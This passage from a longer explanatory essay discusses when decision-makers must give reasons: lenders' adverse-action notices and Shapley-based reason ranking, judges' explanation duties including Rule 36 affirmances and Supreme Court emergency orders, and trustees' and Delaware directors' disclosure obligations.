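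Shanklin and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong when factors interact. A short credit history and heavy use of available credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but only when they occur together. Missed payments raise it by 3 and recent credit inquiries by 2.5, whatever else is in the file. The score is the logarithm of the odds of default, so an increase of 4 multiplies those odds by about 55.

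In half of the possible orders, the short credit history comes before the heavy credit use and adds nothing. In the other half, it comes after and adds 4. It therefore adds 2 on average, as does the heavy credit use.

| Factor | Shapley share | Fall in score if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of credit | 2 | 4 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
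| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would list missed payments and inquiries. But correcting either omitted factor would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed one. If the lender had the wrong figure for credit use, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

The Shapley method divides the joint effect to avoid counting it twice. The last column of the table does count it twice, so it adds up to 13.5, although the whole difference between the two applicants is 9.5. Ranking the factors by that column would also give poor advice to someone planning several improvements. The top two would be credit history and credit use, but correcting both would lower the score by only 4, because once one is corrected, correcting the other has no further effect. Correcting the two factors in the Shapley notice would lower the score by 5.5. The best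 pair to correct is missed payments and either credit history or credit use, which would lower it by 7.

Shanklin and colleagues point out another problem with ranking factors by their individual effects. Some models might impose a penalty if either of two factors is bad. When both are bad, correcting one would leave the penalty in place, so this ranking would give no weight to either. They conclude that the educational purpose of notices is a reason against the Shapley ranking in their example but doesn't establish which ranking should replace it. Individual effects are probably the better guide for catching a single mistake, but a lender would have to test combinations of changes to advise someone on how to qualify.

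The result also depends on the reference applicant. The Wells Fargo researchers discussed several possibilities, but their illustration used someone with a favourable value, at the 75th percentile, on every factor. Shanklin and colleagues prefer someone close to the approval threshold, as in the first of the official methods, because a notice should tell applicants where they fell short of qualifying.

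Regulation B doesn't settle these questions. Its test of substantially similar results assumes that each factor has its own score, and it is unclear what counts as similar when factors work only in combination. Two lenders could use the same model, give the same applicant different reasons, and both plausibly claim to have described the model accurately. These methods do at least calculate reasons from the model's behaviour, which a language model may not do when it explains its own decision.

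### Do the notices work?

There is little direct evidence on whether notices help applicants or deter discrimination. Nearly all American lenders have had to give reasons since 1977, so researchers have no obvious comparison group of similar lenders without that duty.

Racial gaps in lending have persisted even though lenders must explain refusals. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from the National Consumer Law Center, cites a report on mortgage lending by New York's attorney general. In 2023, lenders still refused applicants of colour more often than white applicants, even after accounting for credit scores, income and loan size. The gap might have been wider without the notices, so this doesn't show that they failed.

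A loan officer who refuses someone because of their race can still write "insufficient income", but that commits the lender to a claim others can check. The applicant knows their own income, and an investigator can see whether the lender approved white applicants who earned less. The current *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B* confirms that treating applicants differently on a prohibited ground is illegal if the lender's stated reason is a pretext. But applicants can't see each other's files, so a false reason is risky mainly for a lender that expects a regulator or a court to compare them.

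The notices are often hard to use as advice. Two of the three reasons that Congress gave as examples, a short residence and a recent change of job, can be fixed only by waiting, and the lender doesn't have to say how long. The legal scholars and computer scientists Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan argued in 2020 that reasons of this kind help only if several assumptions hold. One is that changing a factor in the model corresponds to something a person can do, and another is that the lender won't change the model in the meantime. Improving one factor can also make another worse. For example, someone who changes employers to raise their income will have spent less time in their current job.

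These objections matter less to people whose files contain mistakes. If a notice mentions overdue debts, someone who has always paid on time will know that something is wrong, even without further detail. The case for notices is strongest for these people, though it depends on the lender naming the factor that contains the mistake.

### Complex models and the 2026 rule

In a 2022 circular, the CFPB said that lenders had to give accurate reasons for a refusal even if their models were too complex for them to understand. In a 2023 circular on the use of unusual data, it said that if a model rejected someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably be too vague a reason. If a lender reduced a customer's credit because of where they shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague as well, and the lender might have to name the type of shop. In 2008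 the Federal Trade Commission had accused CompuCredit of limiting customers' credit partly because they had used their cards at places such as pawn shops and nightclubs.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with much of its other guidance. The Act and Regulation B, which the circulars had only interpreted, still require specific and accurate reasons. The Federal Reserve's copy of the commentary, as amended in July 2026, still applies the rules to every method of evaluating credit, whether a person or a scoring system makes the assessment. Lenders who use opaque models therefore have the same obligation, but less guidance on how specific their reasons must be.

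In April 2026 the CFPB changed Regulation B, with effect from 21 July. Shanklin and colleagues note that the new rule left the notice requirements in place. It removed the "effects test", under which a neutral lending policy could be illegal if it disproportionately harmed a protected group without sufficient business justification. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the rule also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying and restricts special lending programmes for disadvantaged groups.

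Lenders still may not discriminate intentionally, including by deliberately using a neutral factor as a substitute for race. State laws and the Fair Housing Act may still allow claims about unequal effects, according to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*.

The rule nevertheless makes an accurate notice less useful against discrimination. Suppose a lender's model rejects people who have moved recently, and this excludes far more black applicants than white ones. Before the change, a notice giving "length of residence" as the reason could have alerted an applicant to a possible claim based on the policy's effects. Under the new rule, the applicant would need evidence that the lender used this factor to exclude black people, and the notice doesn't provide that. In October 2026 the National Urban League and an association of community development groups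 in Massachusetts sued over the removal of the effects test and the other two changes, Rouzer reports.

A separate rule in May 2026 removed the requirement for lenders to report their reasons for denying small-business loans. That information would have helped the regulator check whether a lender gave consistent reasons to different businesses.

Other laws focus on the data behind a decision. European courts have applied data protection law to credit scores. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that, from 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado will have to disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, show customers all the data the AI used to deny a loan, and give them a way to correct mistakes. The applicant in Shanklin and colleagues' example could then find the wrong figure for credit use, even though the lender's two principal reasons did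 not mention it.

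## When must a judge explain a ruling?

In American courts, the duty to explain a ruling falls mainly on judges whose work a higher court has to check. A trial judge must give reasons when deciding a civil case without a jury or sending someone to prison. The appeals court that reviews the judgment may uphold it with the single word "affirmed". Juries give no reasons, and the Supreme Court usually gives none when it refuses to hear a case.

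### Trials and sentences

Under Rule 52(a) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge who decides the facts of a civil case without a jury must state their findings of fact and, separately, their conclusions of law, either aloud in court or in writing. An appeals court can overturn the findings of fact only if they are clearly erroneous, so it needs to know what they are. If important findings are missing, the appeals court normally sends the case back for the judge to supply them.

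The same rule excuses judges from stating findings on most motions, including a motion to dismiss a lawsuit because the complaint has no basis in law. Such a ruling can end the case, but appeals courts consider questions of law afresh and can do so without knowing what the trial judge thought. A judge must still state findings when granting or refusing a preliminary injunction, which controls what the parties may do until the trial.

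The findings don't have to be in the judge's own words. In *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985), a trial judge decided that a city had refused to hire a woman as its recreation director because of her sex. He outlined his reasons in a short memorandum and asked her lawyer to draft the detailed findings. The Supreme Court disapproved of judges copying the winning side's draft, but held that even copied findings count as the trial court's own. The official explanation that Rule 52(a) guarantees therefore may not show how the judge reasoned.

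Federal judges once chose sentences within very wide limits, usually without explaining them, and appeals courts rarely interfered. The Sentencing Reform Act of 1984 introduced sentencing guidelines, appeals against sentences and a duty to give reasons. Under 18 U.S.C. 3553(c), the judge must state in open court the reasons for every sentence. If the guidelines recommend a range wider than 24 months, the judge must also explain the choice of a particular point within it. A judge who goes outside the range must give a specific reason, both aloud and in writing.

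A few words can be enough. The federal sentencing guidelines recommended 33 to 41 months in prison for Victor Rita, who was convicted of perjury and related offences. He asked for less because of his poor health, his long military service and the risk that other prisoners would attack him for his past work in law enforcement. The judge discussed these points with the lawyers, said he could not find the range inappropriate, and imposed 33 months. The Supreme Court accepted this explanation in *Rita v. United States* (2007). A judge must say enough to show that they considered the arguments and had a reasoned basis for the decision, but a sentence within the guidelines may need little explanation because the guidelines already supply much of the reasoning.

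*Chavez-Meza v. United States* (2018) required even less. A drug offender was serving 135 months, the bottom of his sentencing range, when the Sentencing Commission lowered the range to between 108 and 135. He asked for the new minimum, but the judge reduced his sentence to 114 months, using a printed form to certify that he had considered the motion and the statutory factors. The Supreme Court upheld the order by five votes to three, partly because the same judge had spoken about the large quantity of drugs at the original sentencing. Justice Kennedy, dissenting, thought the judge should have said slightly more, and suggested that extra boxes on the form might be enough. He had a good point, since nothing in the record explained why the man got 114 months rather than 108. An agency that certified only that it had considered the relevant factors would almost certainly fail the test in *State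 Farm*, the airbag case.

English civil judges have a similar duty without a rule like 52(a). In *English v Emery Reimbold & Strick* (2002), the Court of Appeal heard three appeals by parties who said their trial judges had given inadequate reasons. It said that judges need not deal with every argument, but must identify the issues vital to the result and explain how they resolved them. If a case depended on which of two witnesses to believe, it may be enough to say that one plainly remembered events better. The court dismissed all three appeals because, after going through the evidence and arguments, it could work out why each judge had decided as he did.

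The Court of Appeal also told losing parties to ask the trial judge for fuller reasons before appealing, and said an appeals court could itself send a judgment back for them. This saves the cost of a new trial. But it lets judges defend a decision with reasons written after someone has challenged it, which American courts forbid agencies to do under *Chenery*. A judge who fills a gap months later may be remembering the original reasoning, or may be constructing the best argument for a result they now have to defend.

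### Juries

American jurors don't have to explain their verdict, although lawyers may have to explain why they kept someone off the jury. In a criminal case, jurors normally say only "guilty" or "not guilty" on each charge. Courts also refuse to hear jurors testify about their discussions, with narrow exceptions such as clear evidence of racial bias. In civil cases, the judge can choose to ask the jury specific questions, such as whether a driver was speeding.

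Appeals courts can still review a jury's verdict by asking whether any reasonable jury could have reached it on the evidence, and whether the judge explained the law to the jurors correctly. The first test substitutes possible reasons for the jury's actual ones, which the *Chenery* rule prevents courts from doing for an agency. A conviction reached for a bad reason will therefore stand as long as a good reason was available.

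The European Court of Human Rights considered unexplained verdicts in *Taxquet v Belgium* (2010). A Belgian jury had convicted Richard Taxquet of taking part in the murder of a government minister, André Cools, and he was sentenced to 20 years in prison. At the trial of Taxquet and seven co-defendants, the presiding judge put 32 questions to the jury. Four were about whether Taxquet was guilty of murder and attempted murder, and whether he had planned each crime, but none mentioned anything he was supposed to have done.

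The court held that the right to a fair trial does not oblige jurors to give reasons, but the accused and the public must be able to understand the verdict. Other safeguards can make that possible, such as the judge's directions on the law and evidence, precise questions for the jury, and an appeal. Taxquet could not tell from the four questions which evidence had convinced the jury or how his role differed from those of the other defendants, and Belgian law allowed no appeal on the facts, so his trial had been unfair. In *Judge v United Kingdom* (2011), the court rejected a similar complaint about a Scottish jury because Scottish indictments are detailed, the judge directs the jury in open court, and the accused can appeal.

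The *Taxquet* test is easier to meet than a duty to give reasons. A detailed charge and a careful direction narrow down what the jury must have believed, but they don't show why it believed one witness over another.

### One-word affirmances

Someone who loses a federal trial can usually appeal as of right, but federal appellate rules let the appeals court give judgment without writing an opinion. Several courts have local rules on when to do this. The Federal Circuit's Rule 36 lets that court affirm without an opinion if an opinion would have no value as a precedent and the case meets one of several conditions, for example that the trial court's findings were not clearly erroneous.

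Patent owners argue that Congress requires the Federal Circuit to write an opinion when it reviews a decision of the Patent and Trademark Office. Under section 144 of the patent statute, the court "shall issue to the Director its mandate and opinion" in these appeals. In 2022, the office's appeal board cancelled parts of two patents owned by ParkerVision, a technology company, in reviews requested by the manufacturers TCL and LG. The Federal Circuit heard ParkerVision's appeals on 3 June 2024 and affirmed each decision in one word two days later. By November, the court had done the same in 58 other appeals from the board that year, according to ParkerVision's petition to the Supreme Court.

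ParkerVision argued that lawyers have used "opinion" to mean a court's statement of its reasons, as distinct from its judgment, since the country's founding. Congress required the Federal Circuit's predecessor to issue opinions from 1929 until it abolished that court in 1982. Two years later, it put the word into section 144. Howard Markey, the Federal Circuit's first chief judge, seemed to share this understanding when he told a conference of lawyers that "we do not just render a one-worded decision and go away."

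On the text, ParkerVision has the better argument, because the sentence in section 144 that requires an opinion makes no exception for affirmances. Rule 36 can't create one, since a court's own rules have to be consistent with Acts of Congress. Under section 144, the opinion "shall govern the further proceedings in the case", and when the court affirms there may be no further proceedings, so an opinion would serve little purpose. That is a sensible reason for Congress to add an exception.

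The practical case for Rule 36 is stronger, since the losing party already has an explanation from the board. The two decisions against ParkerVision take up about 200 pages of the appendix to its petition. The European Court of Human Rights accepted a similar argument in *García Ruiz v Spain* (1999), holding that an appeals court may in principle dismiss an appeal by endorsing the lower court's reasons. But the Federal Circuit held in *Rates Technology v. Mediatrix* (2012) that a Rule 36 judgment confirms only that the result was correct, and neither endorses nor rejects any of the reasoning below. If the board gave two grounds, the patent owner can't tell whether the court accepted both.

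CPC Patent Technologies, which owned a patent on securing cards with biometric data such as fingerprints, had a more specific complaint. According to IPWatchdog's *Strike Two for CPC at High Court in Rule 36 Challenge*, three judges of the Federal Circuit reversed the board's ruling against some of the patent's claims in a case brought by the lock company ASSA Abloy. On the same day, the same judges affirmed, without an opinion, a ruling against other claims in a case brought by Apple. CPC said that both appeals depended on whether "associating" data with a place in a card's memory was the same as "defining" that place. There may have been a good reason to decide the appeals differently, such as the wording of the claims or the evidence Apple used, but only the judges know whether they relied on one.

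The Supreme Court refused to hear ParkerVision's case in March 2025. It turned down CPC's two petitions on the question in November 2025 and on 20 April 2026. It also refused petitions in *SurfCast, Inc. v. Microsoft Corp* in January 2026 and *CAO Lighting, Inc. v. Wolfspeed, Inc* in May, according to Fed Circuit Blog. The Federal Circuit still issues Rule 36 judgments. A list of rulings posted with its *DOE v. US* (2026) in June includes a new one in an appeal from the patent office.

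The justices did not explain these refusals, and none of them settles what section 144 means. Justice Frankfurter gave the standard defence of such silence in *Maryland v. Baltimore Radio Show* (1950). He argued that justices may vote against hearing a case for different reasons, many of which have nothing to do with who is right, and that explaining thousands of refusals would leave little time for anything else. His defence is persuasive for most petitions. But refusing to hear the section 144 cases leaves nobody to enforce a duty that Congress appears to have created, because no other court can overrule the Federal Circuit.

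### Unexplained emergency orders

Refusing an appeal leaves the lower court's decision and reasons in place, but the Supreme Court's emergency orders can suspend a decision that a lower court has explained at length. A party asks for such an order before the ordinary appeals have finished, on what critics call the "shadow docket". The party usually wants a stay, which temporarily stops a lower court's order from taking effect. To get one, the government must show that it will probably win, that it will probably suffer irreparable harm without a stay, and that the balance of interests does not count against one.

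The second Trump administration filed its 41st emergency application to the Supreme Court on 28 September 2026, according to Walker (2026), in *Trump leans on SCOTUS shadow docket more than Biden, Obama and Bush*. The Biden administration filed 19 in four years, and the Bush and Obama administrations together filed eight in 16 years. The law professor Steve Vladeck, in *Emergency Orders as Precedents*, counted seven orders between 6 May and late July 2025 in which the Court granted the Trump administration's request without explanation. These were about half of the stays the administration had won by then, according to the legal scholar Carolyn Shapiro, in *When the majority disagrees on the shadow docket*.

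Figures for the whole docket include explained orders and cases that don't involve the administration. According to *Closing the Book on OT2025* (Vladeck, 2026), the full Court granted 31 of the 140 emergency applications it ruled on in the term that ended in October 2025, and 21 of 133 in the next term. ProPublica, which left out routine requests and death penalty cases, counted 63 emergency orders in the first of those terms, compared with 56 signed decisions in argued cases. It found a public record for only 17% of the votes that justices cast on such applications.

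Shapiro points out that the Supreme Court would not accept an unexplained ruling from a trial judge. The test for a preliminary injunction is close to the test for a stay, and if a trial judge granted an injunction without saying why, a higher court would probably send the case back for an explanation.

The orders are hard for other judges to apply. In July 2025 the Court let the administration go ahead with dismantling the Department of Education. The government had argued that the plaintiffs had no standing (a sufficient personal stake to bring the case), that they had sued in the wrong court, and that its plans were lawful. The Court did not say which argument had succeeded. If the problem was standing, different plaintiffs could bring the same case, but if the Court thought the plans were lawful, they would almost certainly lose.

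A deportation case shows how much uncertainty an unexplained ruling can cause. A trial judge had ordered the government to give migrants a chance to object before sending them to countries they had no connection with. On 23 June 2025 the Supreme Court stayed that order without explanation. Justice Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the stay did not affect a later order by the same judge, protecting eight men the government was trying to send to South Sudan. The government had to ask the Court what it had meant. The majority answered that the stay covered both orders, and the government deported the men.

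The Court then said in *Trump v. Boyle*, in July 2025, that its emergency rulings should guide other judges when they decide whether to grant injunctions or stays in similar cases. The judges below had considered the earlier order, which briefly explained why the President could remove members of two other agencies for the time being, and had given reasons for thinking that their case was different. As Vladeck says, a judge can't tell whether two cases are alike without knowing what mattered in the first one. One judge complained to NBC News, in a remark repeated by The Washington Times (2025), that judges "in the trenches" need well-reasoned guidance and too often get minimal explanation.

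In remarks that Bennett and Schmitz broadcast on PBS two days after *Boyle*, Justice Elena Kagan told a California audience that the justices had taken on a responsibility they didn't recognise when they began issuing so many emergency orders. She said they should hold themselves to "a standard of explaining why we're doing what we're doing". She meant both sides of the Court. Shapiro notes that Kagan had apparently joined the majority in two unexplained immigration orders that year.

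Giving no reasons also makes an accusation of bias harder to answer. In the first year of Trump's second term, the Court granted at least part of the request in 24 of 27 emergency orders related to the administration, but in only three of 28 unrelated ones (Bloomberg Government's *Trump Reigns Supreme in High Court Emergency Docket Decisions*). The administration says this is because trial judges have wrongly blocked lawful policies. That may be true of many of the cases, but the Court's reasons would be the best evidence for it.

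### Could an early explanation commit the Court too soon?

Defenders of unexplained orders often say that the justices have too little time. Kannon Shanmugam, who regularly argues before the Court, said that justices need time to agree on reasoning, so an order without reasons is sometimes more expedient (NewsNation's *Trump notches winning streak in Supreme Court emergency docket deluge*). In 2025, however, the Court explained itself more often when it acted fast. Shapiro found that it gave some explanation in six of the seven applications that the administration filed before May, and it decided most of those within five days of receiving the last written arguments. It took between nine and 28 days to decide each of the next nine applications, and explained only three. She suspects that the majority agreed on the result but not on the reasons for it. If so, each justice could have given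 their own reasons, as they do when they disagree in argued cases.

Justice Kavanaugh has made a more serious argument for saying less. In April 2024, when the Court let Idaho enforce its ban on medical treatment for transgender minors, he wrote that an opinion on who will probably win can have a "lock-in effect", because lower courts will treat the justices' first impression as the answer and the Court will lose the benefit of seeing how other judges approach the question. This is Schauer's point about commitment. The argument has some force, because at this stage the justices have read only short written arguments and usually haven't held a hearing.

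In *The Case for Not Writing*, Vladeck replies that the Court does not have to say much about who will win. It could call the question close and explain that one side would suffer much more harm from waiting. He also doubts that early opinions constrain the justices as much as Kavanaugh fears. In 2022 Kavanaugh wrote an opinion explaining his vote to suspend a ruling against Alabama's electoral map, but the next year, after full argument, he voted to uphold the same ruling.

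*Boyle* weakens the argument more, because silence doesn't keep the Court from binding lower courts if it expects them to follow its unexplained orders. An unexplained order may even bind them more broadly than a narrow reason would. In *Trump v. California*, decided on 24 August 2026, the Supreme Court instead gave a narrow reason. It suspended an injunction against the President's order on elections and explained that the states challenging the order probably lacked standing. Other judges could therefore see that the decision did not depend on whether the order was constitutional.

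Katz and Zamir tested experimentally whether stated reasons constrain decision-makers more than bare results do. In their "hard cases", a formal legal rule gives a result that seems unfair on the facts, while in "easy cases" the rule and fairness lead to the same result. They tested whether giving reasons keeps people to the rule in hard cases. They also tested whether an earlier ruling that departed from the rule in a hard case affects how people decide a later easy one, whether an earlier ruling that followed it in an easy case affects a later hard one, and how giving reasons changes both effects. They registered all four experiments in advance, which makes it harder to choose a hypothesis after seeing the data. Stronger effects of earlier rulings when people give reasons would support Kavanaugh's worry, although nine justices negotiating a joint opinion face pressures that someone deciding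 alone does not.

For much of 2026 the Supreme Court seemed to be moving toward explaining its rulings. Besides *Trump v. California*, it gave reasons in Lisa Cook's case in June and in *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026), about checks on voters' citizenship, on 25 September. Four days later it again let the government deport people to countries they had no connection with, again without explanation. Vladeck (2026), in *Four Things That (Really) Bother Me About "D.V.D. III"*, took this as the end of what had looked like a new norm of writing explanations. The Court agreed to hear that case in full, with argument on 9 December 2026, so a reasoned decision should follow, but the government could resume the deportations in the meantime.

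## When must a trustee, company director or benefit-plan administrator explain a decision?

Trustees and company directors manage other people's money and owe them strict duties of loyalty, but they usually don't have to explain their decisions. English courts have let trustees keep their reasons private since 1851. Courts in Delaware, where most large American public companies are incorporated, presume that directors acted properly unless someone shows otherwise. These rules are hard to reconcile with the idea that unequal power creates a duty to give reasons, since a trustee may have complete control over whether a relative receives anything.

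Administrators of American employee benefit plans are also fiduciaries, but a federal statute requires them to give specific written reasons whenever they deny a claim.

### Trustees' choices between beneficiaries

An Englishman named Beloved Wilkes left money to educate a boy and instructed his trustees to prefer candidates from certain parishes. In 1848 a Mr Gale, who lived in one of those parishes, applied for his son. The trustees replied that the funds were "not at present applicable" to the boy's education. Gale later discovered that on the same day they had chosen Charles Joyce, who came from outside the preferred parishes.

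Gale and four other residents went to court, but in *Re Beloved Wilkes' Charity* (1851) the Lord Chancellor, Lord Truro, refused to intervene. He said that a court could ask whether trustees had acted honestly and fairly, but not usually whether they had chosen well. The court could correct trustees if they gave a reason that didn't justify their choice, but it had no means of finding fault if they said only that they had "met and considered and come to a conclusion". He thought it was often prudent for trustees to stay silent, and praised these trustees for saying nothing hurtful about Gale or his son. He also worried that if trustees explained their harmless decisions, people would become suspicious when they kept quiet about delicate ones.

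Under this rule, trustees who explain themselves take a risk that silent trustees avoid. American agencies have the opposite incentive, because a court may set aside a decision they haven't explained.

The leading modern case concerns a trust that the seventh Marquess of Londonderry set up in 1934 with colliery shares. The trustees could choose how to divide the money among his descendants, of whom there were 22 by the 1960s. When the trustees decided to distribute the remaining capital, his daughter, Lady Helen Walsh, thought her share was too small. The trustees gave her the accounts and the documents recording past distributions, but refused to show her the minutes of their meetings or their letters. A judge ordered them to disclose these as well, because under earlier cases trust documents belonged to the beneficiaries.

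In *Re Londonderry* (1964), three Court of Appeal judges reversed most of that order. Lord Justice Harman thought nobody would agree to be a trustee if they had to defend their motives afterwards. He added that if beneficiaries could read the minutes, trustees would have to write nothing down or destroy their papers after every meeting. Lord Justice Danckwerts thought that trustees couldn't weigh one relative's claims against another's without confidentiality, and that disclosure might cause "infinite trouble in the family". Lord Justice Salmon argued that a court could not overturn an honest decision, so the trustees' reasons were "immaterial".

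Salmon's argument resembles the US Supreme Court's reasoning in *Roth* and has the same weakness. Trustees must not act from an improper motive, and their reasons are the best evidence of their motive. The judges partly addressed this by saying that a beneficiary who sues the trustees for bad faith can obtain the relevant documents. But to bring that claim honestly, she needs some grounds for suspecting bad faith, and she can't see the documents that might supply them.

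### Accounts and reasons

The accounts showed Lady Helen where the money had gone, but not why the trustees had sent it there. Trustees have to provide accounts because they could otherwise take the money without anyone finding out. In *Armitage v Nurse* (1998), quoted in the Government of Bermuda's *In the Matter of a Trust*, Lord Justice Millett said that every trust has an irreducible core of obligations that beneficiaries can enforce, and that there would be no trust without them.

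The older theory that beneficiaries own the trust documents worked badly for people who would receive something only if the trustees chose to pay them. Vadim Schmidt was in roughly that position. According to Maitland Chambers' *Vadim Schmidt v Rosewood Trust Ltd (2003)*, his father helped set up two Isle of Man trusts, which received more than $105 million, and died in 1997 without a will. Schmidt asked for accounts and information about the assets, but the trustee company argued that he had no right to this information because he owned no interest in the trusts.

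The Privy Council, a court in London that hears appeals from some Commonwealth countries and British dependencies, rejected this argument in 2003. It held that disclosure is part of a court's power to supervise trusts, and that a person can ask for it without owning any of the trust property. But nobody is automatically entitled to a document. A judge has to balance the request against other people's privacy, and can order the trustees to black out passages or show the papers only to professional advisers. *Schmidt* widened the group of people who could ask for information, but it did not require trustees to explain their choices, because Mr Schmidt had asked only for financial information.

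Holmes (2026), in *BX v. T*, describes *Schmidt* as still the leading statement of the law. In the case Holmes discusses, the applicant was not yet a possible recipient of money from the trust, but others had the power to add them to it. The Guernsey Court of Appeal considered how much protection such a person needed and refused disclosure.

Trustees now find it very difficult to withhold accounts. Walls, of the law firm Burges Salmon, writes that a court would order disclosure in all but extraordinary cases. He also describes *Lewis v Tamplin* (2018), which held that the *Londonderry* principle protects choices about who should benefit, but not decisions about running the trust. A beneficiary therefore has a better chance of learning why the trustees sold a field than why they paid her cousin. In the United States, the Uniform Trust Code, which most states have adopted in some form, requires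 trustees to report at least annually on the trust's assets, income and payments, but doesn't expressly require them to give reasons for discretionary choices.

### A letter in a sealed envelope

People who set up discretionary trusts often write the trustees a non-binding "wish letter" about how they hope the trustees will use their discretion. *Breakspear & Ors v Ackland & Anor* (2008), decided by the High Court of Justice, was the first English decision on whether beneficiaries may read such a letter.

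Basil Dunning arranged a trust of farmland and other property in 1995, during his divorce, and signed a wish letter that March. He died in 2002. Three of his children first learned of the trust in 2005 and asked to see the letter to know what to expect. The trustees were Dunning's widow, whom the trustees had added as a beneficiary, and an accountant who had been his friend. They refused, saying that the letter would cause family discord.

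Mr Justice Briggs held that *Londonderry* was still good law and covered wish letters, because they exist only to help trustees make a confidential decision. In his view, confidentiality mainly benefits the family. It lets trustees make discreet inquiries, for example about whether a beneficiary has a fatal illness that he doesn't know about. It also reduces litigation, which can consume much of a family's money, and makes it easier to find people willing to take on an "arduous unpaid office".

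Other lawyers wanted more openness. In the 1992 Australian case *Hartigan Nominees v Rydge*, Justice Michael Kirby dismissed the older English decisions as paternalistic. *Underhill and Hayton*, a textbook on trusts, argued that beneficiaries can't complain that trustees ignored the purposes of a trust if nobody tells them what those purposes were. Briggs replied that this assumed beneficiaries could challenge whether a decision was sensible, when English law had let them challenge only whether it was honest and fair. He admitted that bad trustees might hide behind confidentiality, but thought the risk was manageable because a court could override that confidentiality.

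The power to override confidentiality is of limited help to beneficiaries, because Briggs also said that a court would not ordinarily intervene over an unexplained refusal unless the beneficiary had evidence of bad faith or unfairness. Beneficiaries who need disclosure to get that evidence are therefore the least likely to receive it. Secrecy can also leave mistakes uncorrected. Briggs imagined a wish letter that makes a damaging claim about a beneficiary, which only the beneficiary could confirm or deny. He thought trustees should be free to disclose such a letter, but if they decide not to, the beneficiary won't know there is anything to correct. The worry about discouraging volunteers is also much weaker for a professional trust company, which charges for its work.

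Because the Dunning trustees had given a reason, Briggs could examine whether it was rational. He read the letter, which was in a sealed envelope, and decided that refusing to disclose it was reasonable. He nevertheless proposed to order disclosure because the trustees intended to ask a court to approve their final distribution of the property, and the children would need to see the letter to respond. Trustees can protect themselves by having a court approve a controversial decision in advance, but they have to explain the decision to get that approval.

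### Directors' ordinary decisions

In 1872 English judges extended the *Beloved Wilkes* rule to company directors who refused to allow a share transfer. Delaware gives directors a similar freedom through the business judgment rule. A court presumes that they informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed that the decision was best for the company. Unless a shareholder rebuts that presumption, the decision stands if it could have had any rational business purpose.

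The directors don't have to say what that purpose was. In *Shlensky v. Wrigley* (1968), a shareholder in the Chicago Cubs, a baseball club incorporated in Delaware, complained that the club was losing money because its president refused to install lights for night games out of concern for the neighbourhood. An Illinois appeals court upheld the dismissal of the lawsuit and suggested business reasons of its own, such as the risk that a declining neighbourhood would keep fans away and make the stadium less valuable. Under *Chenery*, a court could not have supplied its own reasons to uphold a federal agency's decision.

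Shareholders have some advantages over the beneficiaries of a family trust. They can normally sell their shares and vote against the directors. A shareholder with a proper purpose, such as investigating credible signs of wrongdoing, can also inspect company records, including the kind of minutes that Lady Helen could not see.

Directors must disclose more when they ask shareholders to vote, for instance on a merger. They must then give shareholders all the material facts, which the Delaware Court of Chancery described in *Dodiya v. Franklin* (2026) as those a reasonable shareholder would probably consider important in deciding how to vote. A shareholder who complains about an omission doesn't have to prove it would have changed anyone's vote.

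Directors' duty of disclosure to shareholders mainly covers facts, but a director's reasons can be among them. In *Appel v. Berkman* (2018), the founder and chairman of a timeshare company abstained when its board voted to sell it. The company told shareholders that he had abstained, but not that he thought mismanagement had lowered the price and that it was the wrong time to sell. The Delaware Supreme Court held that shareholders might well have found those reasons important. They had to decide whether to accept the price, and he perhaps knew the company best. The court did not require every director to explain every vote.

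### Conflicts of interest and the 2025 amendments

The business judgment rule gives much less protection when directors or a controlling shareholder have a personal interest in a deal. Traditionally, the defendants then had to prove "entire fairness", which means that both the price and the process were fair to the company and its shareholders (Lowenstein Sandler, *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Heightened Protection for Controlling Stockholder Transactions*, 2026). They had to justify the deal itself, but only after somebody sued.

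In March 2025, Delaware's legislature made that test easier to avoid. Under earlier decisions, a controlling shareholder could avoid it only with approval from both an independent committee of directors and a majority of the other shareholders. Either approval is now enough, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21*, but a controlling shareholder taking the company private still needs both. Similar protections cover deals in which directors or officers have an interest. If a deal meets the conditions, courts can neither block it nor award damages for breach of fiduciary duty.

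The amendments therefore affect who receives an explanation. A company that chooses a shareholder vote must still give shareholders the material facts. If it relies on a committee instead, the committee must have those facts, but the other shareholders may learn much less.

A Clearway Energy shareholder challenged the amendments, alleging that the company had overpaid its majority shareholder for an interest in a wind project. Skadden's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions* (2026) reports that the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the amendments in February 2026. Sidley's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Section 144 Safe Harbor Amendments* (2026) adds that they apply even to earlier deals, unless a shareholder had sued or demanded records before 17 February 2025.

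Lower courts have begun to apply the new rules, which presume that directors are independent if the board has found them so under stock exchange standards. This presumption makes their independence harder to challenge. In June 2026 a judge applied it in a dispute about directors' own pay and a $50 million share grant to their company's chairman. She dismissed some claims and let others proceed, according to A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Applies Section 144 Heightened Independence Presumption* (2026).

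In *Dodiya*, decided that August, the same judge refused to apply the new protections at an early stage of a lawsuit, because the alleged facts, which she had to accept as true at that stage, could take the deal outside them. The shareholder alleged that the chief executive of Whole Earth Brands, a maker of sweeteners, had secretly sent his father's investment firm a report valuing the company at $9.73 a share, when the market price was $3.84. The father's side bought shares and then bid for the rest. After the board discovered the leak, the chief executive refused to promise not to share more information. He resigned from that job but stayed on the board, which sent him confidential papers about the sale and let him attend a briefing on it. Shareholders were later asked to approve a price of $4.875 and told, in the same document, that he had received no information about the process from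 the company.

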